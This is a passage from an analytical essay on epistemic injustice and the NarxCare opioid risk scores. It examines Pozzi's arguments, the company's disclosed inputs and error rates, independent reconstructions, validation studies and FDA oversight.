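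Clinicians can also become dependent on a system without any legal threat. *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications* (Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven, 2025) argues that in life-critical care, where a clinician may have no way to check an output on the spot, the clinician can be morally obliged to comply, because ignoring the system would mean taking a risk that nobody could justify at that moment. Opioid prescribing often doesn't fit this description. A doctor can usually take the time to call a pharmacy. Refusing the drug because of a high score is often safer for the doctor, but it carries a serious risk for the patient, who may be left in severe pain.

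A procedure that ignores patients whoever is on duty differs in kind from one doctor's prejudice, but institutions can have such procedures without any software. Anderson's account is about institutions in general, and Pozzi accepts that a rigid paper protocol can also exclude a patient's knowledge. NarxCare differs from such a protocol mainly in degree, because it is harder to inspect and looks more objective.

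### What would put it right?

Neither of Pozzi's two 2023 papers on the scores offers a remedy, as the companion paper acknowledges. In *Ubuntu as a complementary perspective for addressing epistemic (in)justice*, Ferlito and De Proost tried to fill this gap with Ubuntu, a Southern African concept that emphasizes people's close connections with one another. They recommend involving communities and treating responsibility as a matter of preventing future harm. In *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, De Proost and Pozzi (2024) also looked beyond the individual doctor and considered how untrustworthy institutions might repair themselves.

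A year later, Pozzi (2025) makes more practical suggestions in *Dimensions of Algorithmic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*. Pozzi takes up a proposal for "epistemic humility", which asks people in power to question their own authority and make room for other views. Medical schools would teach students to treat an AI output as one piece of information that needs context. Pozzi also wants more realistic public claims about what AI can do, and sees some promise in using generative AI to help patients describe their symptoms, as long as doctors don't trust the AI's version over the patient's.

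Humility is an odd remedy for Pozzi to recommend, because it is a virtue of the listener and the 2023 paper argued that such virtues were not enough. A humble doctor is more likely to believe Kathryn, but prescribing opioids would be just as risky for the doctor.

Drawing on the paper with Buijsman and van den Hoven, Pozzi also suggests that clinicians reach their own conclusions in parallel with the system instead of only monitoring it. For NarxCare, this would probably mean hiding the score until the doctor had talked to the patient and recorded a judgment. Many hospitals now do nearly the reverse and display the score in the patient's header or beside the vital signs. The change could greatly reduce automation bias, but it would help less when a doctor reaches an independent conclusion and is then afraid to act on it.

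The 2026 paper with Santoni de Sio comes closest to dealing with that fear, because it is about who is really in control. It starts from "meaningful human control", a standard for which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed a philosophical account in 2018. Their account requires more than having a person somewhere in the process. At least one person must understand what the technology can do and accept moral responsibility for it, and the whole arrangement of software, people and rules must respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved. The paper concentrates on this last requirement, called the tracking condition. In Kathryn's case, the fact that the drugs were for her pets was a relevant reason, and the arrangement did not respond to it.

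Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe three ways in which patients' reasons can fail to get through:

- **Objectification.** Staff treat the patient as a source of data, to be read off from scans, tests and records, and do not ask what she knows. The paper places Kathryn's discharge here.
- **Capacity.** After repeated dismissals, patients lose confidence in their ability to explain themselves and eventually become worse at it. The paper compares this with Iris Marion Young's essay "Throwing Like a Girl", which argues that girls throw differently because they have absorbed social expectations, and not because of biology.
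- **Self-silencing.** Patients could explain themselves perfectly well but decide that there is no point. They confirm or deny symptoms and keep the rest to themselves. Dotson calls this "testimonial smothering".

The last two would be hard to detect in a clinic, where a doctor might see a cooperative patient who gives short answers and doesn't complain about the score. But Pozzi offers little evidence that NarxCare causes either of them. She calls the self-silencing scenario "not too far-fetched". For the loss of capacity, she relies on the interviews by Hildebran and colleagues, which she describes as being about risk scores, although the quoted remarks were about PDMP reports.

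The paper concludes from these constraints that epistemic justice is a condition of meaningful human control, because an arrangement can't respond to reasons that patients never get to give or that nobody takes seriously. Inviting patients to take part in design is not enough, because designers may fit patients' views into a problem that the designers have already defined. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio call for methods that give patients and clinicians real power over how such systems are built and used, for funded long-term research programs, and for regulation of large technology companies. They leave concrete proposals for decision-support systems to future research.

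Their own standard supports a more modest step. The arrangement includes the doctor and the law as well as the software, so it could respond to Kathryn's explanation even if the algorithm never did. A rule protecting doctors who record a good reason for prescribing despite a high score would give her explanation some force without requiring Bamboo Health to change its software.

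## Does the evidence on the scoring system support the argument?

When Pozzi wrote the 2023 paper, outsiders had to infer how NarxCare worked from marketing material and legal research. That September, the company behind NarxCare published a 30-page overview with the inputs, their approximate weights and some test results. The overview undermines several of Pozzi's premises about what goes into the scores, but its test results give a new reason to doubt that a high score justifies distrusting a patient.

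### What goes into the scores?

According to Bamboo Health's overview, the Overdose Risk Score uses nine inputs, all from the PDMP. Six measure how much medication a patient received: opioid and sedative totals over various periods, and prescriptions above a high daily opioid dose. The other three count pharmacies and prescribers. The opioid total for the past year carries the most weight, at about 25 to 30 percent, followed by the number of pharmacies. The number of prescribers over two years, the classic sign of doctor shopping, ranks only sixth.

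*Dosing Discrimination* gives a longer list, and Pozzi relied on it. The evidence for the items on that list varies a lot:

| Alleged input | Evidence that it counts | The company's position |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prescribers and pharmacies | The 2023 overview lists both | Confirmed |
| Paying in cash | A 2017 company presentation that Oliva cites | Payment method is not included |
| Distance traveled | A company blog post that Oliva cites | Not on the 2023 list |
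| Criminal history | Older company documents named it as possible data | Never included |
| Sexual trauma | The sources Oliva cites concern other data | Never included |

The claim about sexual trauma is the weakest. Its footnote describes states that put criminal-justice and child-welfare records into their PDMPs, but it doesn't mention sexual trauma or show that an algorithm scores those records. A different instrument, a questionnaire called the Opioid Risk Tool, does ask about sexual abuse before adolescence. An essay in Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'* mentions women who could not get opioids after answering it. Somebody may have confused the algorithm with the questionnaire, though that is a guess.

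The claim that NarxCare uses criminal history is harder to dismiss. Axios reported that earlier company material had described criminal history, health records and insurance claims as data the software could evaluate. The company replied that NarxCare had never analyzed such data. Outsiders can't fully check this, but a sales document describing what the software could do is weak evidence that NarxCare used these data.

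These corrections weaken some of Pozzi's claims about discrimination. The inference that women will "by default" have higher scores relied on sexual trauma, so it is no longer supported. The point about rural patients and long drives has a similar problem, though the model may still fit rural patients badly because only about 5 percent of the training cases were rural. Patients who see several specialists are still at risk of higher scores, because the prescriber and pharmacy counts are real inputs.

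The overview also documents a problem for people in treatment for addiction. Buprenorphine, a standard treatment, is itself an opioid, and the model counts it toward the patient's opioid dose. Taking the medicine meant to protect them can therefore raise a patient's score. The company warns clinicians about this, but the warning helps only if they read it. This problem is better evidence that the scores disadvantage a stigmatized group than anything in the disputed part of the list.

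Kathryn's case can be explained without any of the disputed inputs. Her pets' medicines could have raised her recorded doses, and the vets and their pharmacies could have raised her counts of prescribers and pharmacies.

### How much of the system is really opaque?

Pozzi blamed both complexity and secrecy for the system's opacity, but the overview shows that the system is mostly simple. The three Narx Scores involve no machine learning. The software converts each count into a percentile, averages the percentiles over four time periods and then takes a weighted average. In the company's worked example, a patient has averages of 77 for prescribers, 61 for pharmacies, 84 for opioid dose, 0 for sedative dose and 57 for overlapping prescriptions. The weights are 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2, so the weighted average is 504 divided by 8, or 63. The last digit of the score is the number of active opioid prescriptions.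 This patient has two, so the Narcotic score is 632.

The Overdose Risk Score comes from logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. The company calls this machine learning, as many textbooks would, but it is one of the simple methods that Pozzi accepts as usually interpretable.

Secrecy was a problem when Pozzi was writing. The California Society of Addiction Medicine (2022), whose members are specialists in the field, had to write to the state to ask about the components that generate the scores. Some of the secrecy remains. The overview includes only sample tables for turning counts into percentiles, and it gives rough weights for the Overdose Risk Score instead of the exact formula. It also describes version 1 of that score and refers users of version 2, which has different variables, to separate material. The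 current Bamboo Health FAQ mentions ten inputs rather than nine, without listing them. The company says it gives the inputs and weights to its clients, who do not include patients.

With the full tables, a doctor could recalculate Kathryn's Narcotic score without her pets' prescriptions and see how far it fell. Undisclosed tables are a much easier problem to solve than an algorithm nobody can understand, and a state that pays for the software could make full disclosure a condition of the contract.

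Even if the formula were disclosed and a doctor understood it perfectly, the score alone would not distinguish some patients with different prescription histories. The overview explains that a patient with low doses from many prescribers and a patient with high doses from one prescriber can both get a middling score. For this reason, it tells clinicians always to look at the underlying record.

### Does a high score mean addiction?

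The company trained the Overdose Risk Score on more than 5,000 people in a Midwestern state who had died of unintentional overdoses between 2013 and 2016. It compared them with about 500,000 patients of similar age and the same gender who took controlled drugs and did not die of an overdose. Since this score is based on overdose deaths and the Narx Scores measure exposure to drugs, neither type of score measures addiction. Someone taking a high dose for cancer pain may be in real danger of an overdose without being addicted.

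People nevertheless read the scores as signs of misuse, and the company encouraged this. Bamboo Health (2021) advertised NarxCare as a "substance use disorder platform" that offered "objective insight into potential drug misuse". Even Buonora and colleagues, clinicians who criticize the system, describe the Narx Scores as a purported measure of a patient's risk of non-medical use.

This supports Pozzi's claim that the system changes what "high risk" means. Clinicians come to treat a number about doses and deaths as a judgment about whether someone is an addict, and the patient has no part in the change. But Pozzi attributes the power to set meanings to the algorithm, while the evidence points at least as much to the people who named, sold and interpreted its output.

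### How many flagged patients are really at risk?

In February 2026, Wang, Stofer and colleagues reported the first independent attempt to rebuild the model from the overview, in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*. They used two large datasets, California's PDMP and a national database of insurance claims. They reconstructed the company's inputs as closely as the data allowed and tried both logistic regression and more powerful methods such as neural networks. They also added facts about patients and their neighborhoods, including age, income and education.

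They then measured precision, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. The company reports 0.75, but the rebuilt models' precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32. If the company's figure held in a clinic, 25 of every 100 flagged patients would be false alarms, compared with 68 to 99 at the rebuilt models' precision.

Wang and colleagues are cautious about comparing their results with the company's. They couldn't predict overdose deaths with either dataset. In the California data they predicted whether a patient would receive medication for opioid addiction, which misses people who never get treatment and many who get methadone at special clinics. In the insurance data they predicted diagnosed opioid-related harms, but those records exclude Medicaid patients and don't identify pharmacies, so the second most important input was missing. They say explicitly that they are not claiming the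 company's results are wrong. They suggest the gap may come from undisclosed inputs or data processing, or from a flaw that let information about the outcome leak into the model.

Most of it has a simpler explanation, which is that precision depends heavily on how common the outcome is in the group tested. According to Bamboo Health, the model flagged 57 percent of the people who died and wrongly flagged 19 percent of those who didn't. In a test group of 100 people who died and 100 who lived, 57 of the 76 flags would be correct. That is a precision of 75 percent, exactly the company's figure. The overview doesn't give the makeup of the test group, but the numbers only fit if about half of the people in it had died.

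No clinic has patients like that. In the company's full dataset, about 1 in 100 had died. With the same error rates, 10,000 such patients would include 57 correct flags and 1,881 false ones, so only about 3 of every 100 flagged patients would have died. The same calculation works for the outcomes that Wang and colleagues studied, which affected about 1 in 100 patients in the California data and 1 in 9 in the insurance data:

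| Basis of the estimate | Share of all patients with the outcome | Of 100 flagged patients, number with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Company's original test | About 50% | 75 |
| Company's test in a second state | About 50% | 52 |
| Original error rates, rarer outcome | 1% | 3 |
| Original error rates, rarer outcome | 11% | 27 |
| Rebuilt models of Wang and colleagues | About 1% or 11% | 1 to 32 |

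The rebuilt models therefore did about as well as the company's own error rates would predict. The study shows that 0.75 is a very misleading guide to what a flag means for a real patient, but not that the company inflated its results or is hiding a better model.

The result from the second state is more worrying, because the model flagged 63 percent of those who died and 59 percent of those who lived, which is hardly better than chance. The company points out that the sample had only about 400 deaths, and that illegal opioids, which never appear in a PDMP, were killing many more people by 2017–2023.

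Very high scores are more informative. In the original data, about 8 of every 100 people with scores of 500 or more had died, and in the second state about 4 of every 100. Both figures depend on how many survivors the company chose to include, and the true shares are probably lower, since overdose deaths are much rarer than 1 in 100 in most groups of patients. Even a 4 percent risk of death would be a good reason for a doctor to talk to a patient about safety, but not to disbelieve them.

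### Who gets flagged by mistake?

In *Validation and threshold identification* (2021), Cochran, Brown and colleagues tested the Narcotic score against a World Health Organization questionnaire about substance use. The participants were 1,523 people picking up opioid prescriptions at 19 pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana, according to Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Supports NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* (2024). The researchers concluded that the score could be a useful first screen, with 86.5 percent accuracy.

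The score missed 13.4 percent of participants, who had low scores but moderate or high risk on the questionnaire. The 86.5 percent is almost exactly everyone else, so it seems to count people with needlessly high scores as successes. The researchers reason that these people might benefit from a check for badly controlled pain, and they did tend to have worse pain, more disability and poorer health. Flagging them is helpful if it leads to better pain care, but if it leads a doctor to refuse them opioids, the error affects some of the patients who need relief most.

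Oliva adds that the study tested only one of the four scores and left out people taking buprenorphine and people who don't speak English. It also did not track what happened to patients afterwards.

In the other study, Delcher and colleagues looked at patients whose records suggested doctor or pharmacy shopping. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio report that 20 percent of these patients had cancer. The finding is about a pattern in prescription records, not the scores themselves, but the same doctor and pharmacy visits count toward the scores.

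### When is it unjust to doubt a patient?

Pozzi accepts that a doctor may doubt a patient for good reason. Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, uses this point to challenge the whole literature. To call a loss of credibility unjust, a writer has to show that the patient deserved more. Hummel thinks writers on medical AI often presume this. They also presume that prejudice lowers a patient's credibility, although there is much better evidence for automation bias, which need not involve prejudice.

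Hummel also uses a condition from Byskov that Pozzi did not apply to physicians, which is that a person can be wronged as a knower only if they have relevant knowledge. Airline passengers care about landing safely, but the pilot does them no injustice by not asking them how to fly the plane. If an AI system judged addiction risk better than patients and doctors could, ignoring their views on that risk might not be an injustice either.

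Hummel nevertheless accepts that NarxCare causes an epistemic injustice, because its accuracy is poor, especially if the errors fall unequally, and clinicians more or less have to use it. Patients and doctors then lose credibility even though they know things that the score misses.

This verdict is more favorable to Pozzi than Hummel's standard justifies. Hummel asks for evidence of prejudice, or of some other feature that makes a loss of credibility unjust, such as Anderson's institutional exclusion. Inaccuracy alone is not evidence of either. Hummel also says that what matters is the system's accuracy relative to the judgment it would replace, but none of the studies compares the scores with doctors' unaided judgment, which might be less accurate.

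The Ohio and Indiana study comes close to comparing the score with patients' testimony. The researchers judged the score against a questionnaire, which meant treating patients' own answers as more reliable. Patients probably answer more frankly in a study than when they need a prescription, but this is at least some evidence that their testimony contains information the score lacks.

Hummel recognizes a danger in asking for evidence. Standard tests show nothing wrong in people with fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain. Someone who accepted only test results as evidence would dismiss these patients and then find no proof that the dismissal was unjust. Hummel responds by widening what counts as evidence, since nobody can do without evidence altogether.

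*The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, Burns's reply to Pozzi's companion paper, defends such systems more directly. Burns points out that doctors are also opaque and inconsistent, and that nobody can examine a physician's biases on a given day. A formal system can apply the same standard to everyone, and people can inspect and improve it. Burns calls a system rigorous if people can question it at least as fully as they could reasonably expect to question a person doing the same job, but concedes that current PDMP systems may not qualify.

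Judging by the overview, NarxCare is closer to this standard than Pozzi assumed. Anyone can now see that buprenorphine counts toward the opioid dose and object to it, which would be much harder if the same bias existed only in thousands of doctors' heads. But consistency is only valuable if the rule is a good one, and a rule can be consistent while wrongly raising every cancer patient's score for seeing several specialists.

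### What would an accurate score change?

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio think that better metrics would not be enough, because clinicians can learn some relevant things only from what patients say. They accept that the importance of patients' testimony varies, and that it may matter less in radiology. They also repeat Oliva's list of inputs without discussing the company's overview, but this part of their argument doesn't depend on the list.

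Kathryn's case supports Pozzi's claims. A score built from dispensing records cannot show that the drugs went to her pets, however well it predicts outcomes for patients in general. If 95 of every 100 flagged patients were misusing opioids, a doctor would be justified in doubting Kathryn at first, but would still owe her a chance to explain.

A doctor also can't conclude from an accurate prediction of high risk that a patient would be better off without opioids. *Dosing Discrimination* describes a 2021 study by the economist Angela Kilby, who did not test NarxCare itself but built a similar model from insurance claims and looked at what happened when opioid prescribing fell across the board. Patients with a high predicted risk of opioid addiction did not benefit more from the cut than other patients. Moving prescriptions from high-scoring to low-scoring patients might even have increased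 addiction.

Hummel distinguishes asking whether a tool solves a medical problem from the earlier step of deciding what the problem is, which helps to separate Pozzi's two charges. Hummel's example is Pozzi's worry that reducing prescriptions could become a goal in itself. Hummel accepts that excluding patients from that decision can be an injustice. Accuracy would not prevent it, because a tool can be very accurate and still serve a goal that patients had no say in.

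Pozzi's argument about hermeneutical injustice mostly concerns this earlier stage, so much of it would still hold if the score were accurate. An accurate score would weaken the charge of testimonial injustice far more, since a doctor would then often have good grounds to doubt a patient's testimony. It would also remove one of Pozzi's reasons for calling the system's privilege unwarranted, which is that the system relies on questionable proxies.

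Finally, Hummel says that even a real epistemic injustice might be acceptable if the system did enough good. That may be true of some medical AI, but evidence that NarxCare does much good is hard to find. Oliva notes that research rarely links PDMPs to fewer overdose deaths.

### Has a regulator checked the system?

In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy, a nonprofit, asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to declare NarxCare a misbranded medical device and take it off the market. NarxCare's maker told Axios that the product was exempt because it makes no clinical recommendations. According to Inside Health Policy, the FDA denied the petition because a citizen petition cannot trigger enforcement, but said it would investigate. The denial did not settle whether the scores work. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. The 2022 version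 included a statement that disease risk scores need oversight, but the FDA deleted it, according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a legal commentary by Gonzalez and Newberger (2026). Wang and colleagues, however, attribute the statement to the new version. Gonzalez and Newberger report that the new version does not formally exempt risk scores, but lists several that the FDA will choose not to regulate, such as one that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. They add that a score that predicts such an event within 24 hours would still need review. The revision makes an FDA review of NarxCare less likely.
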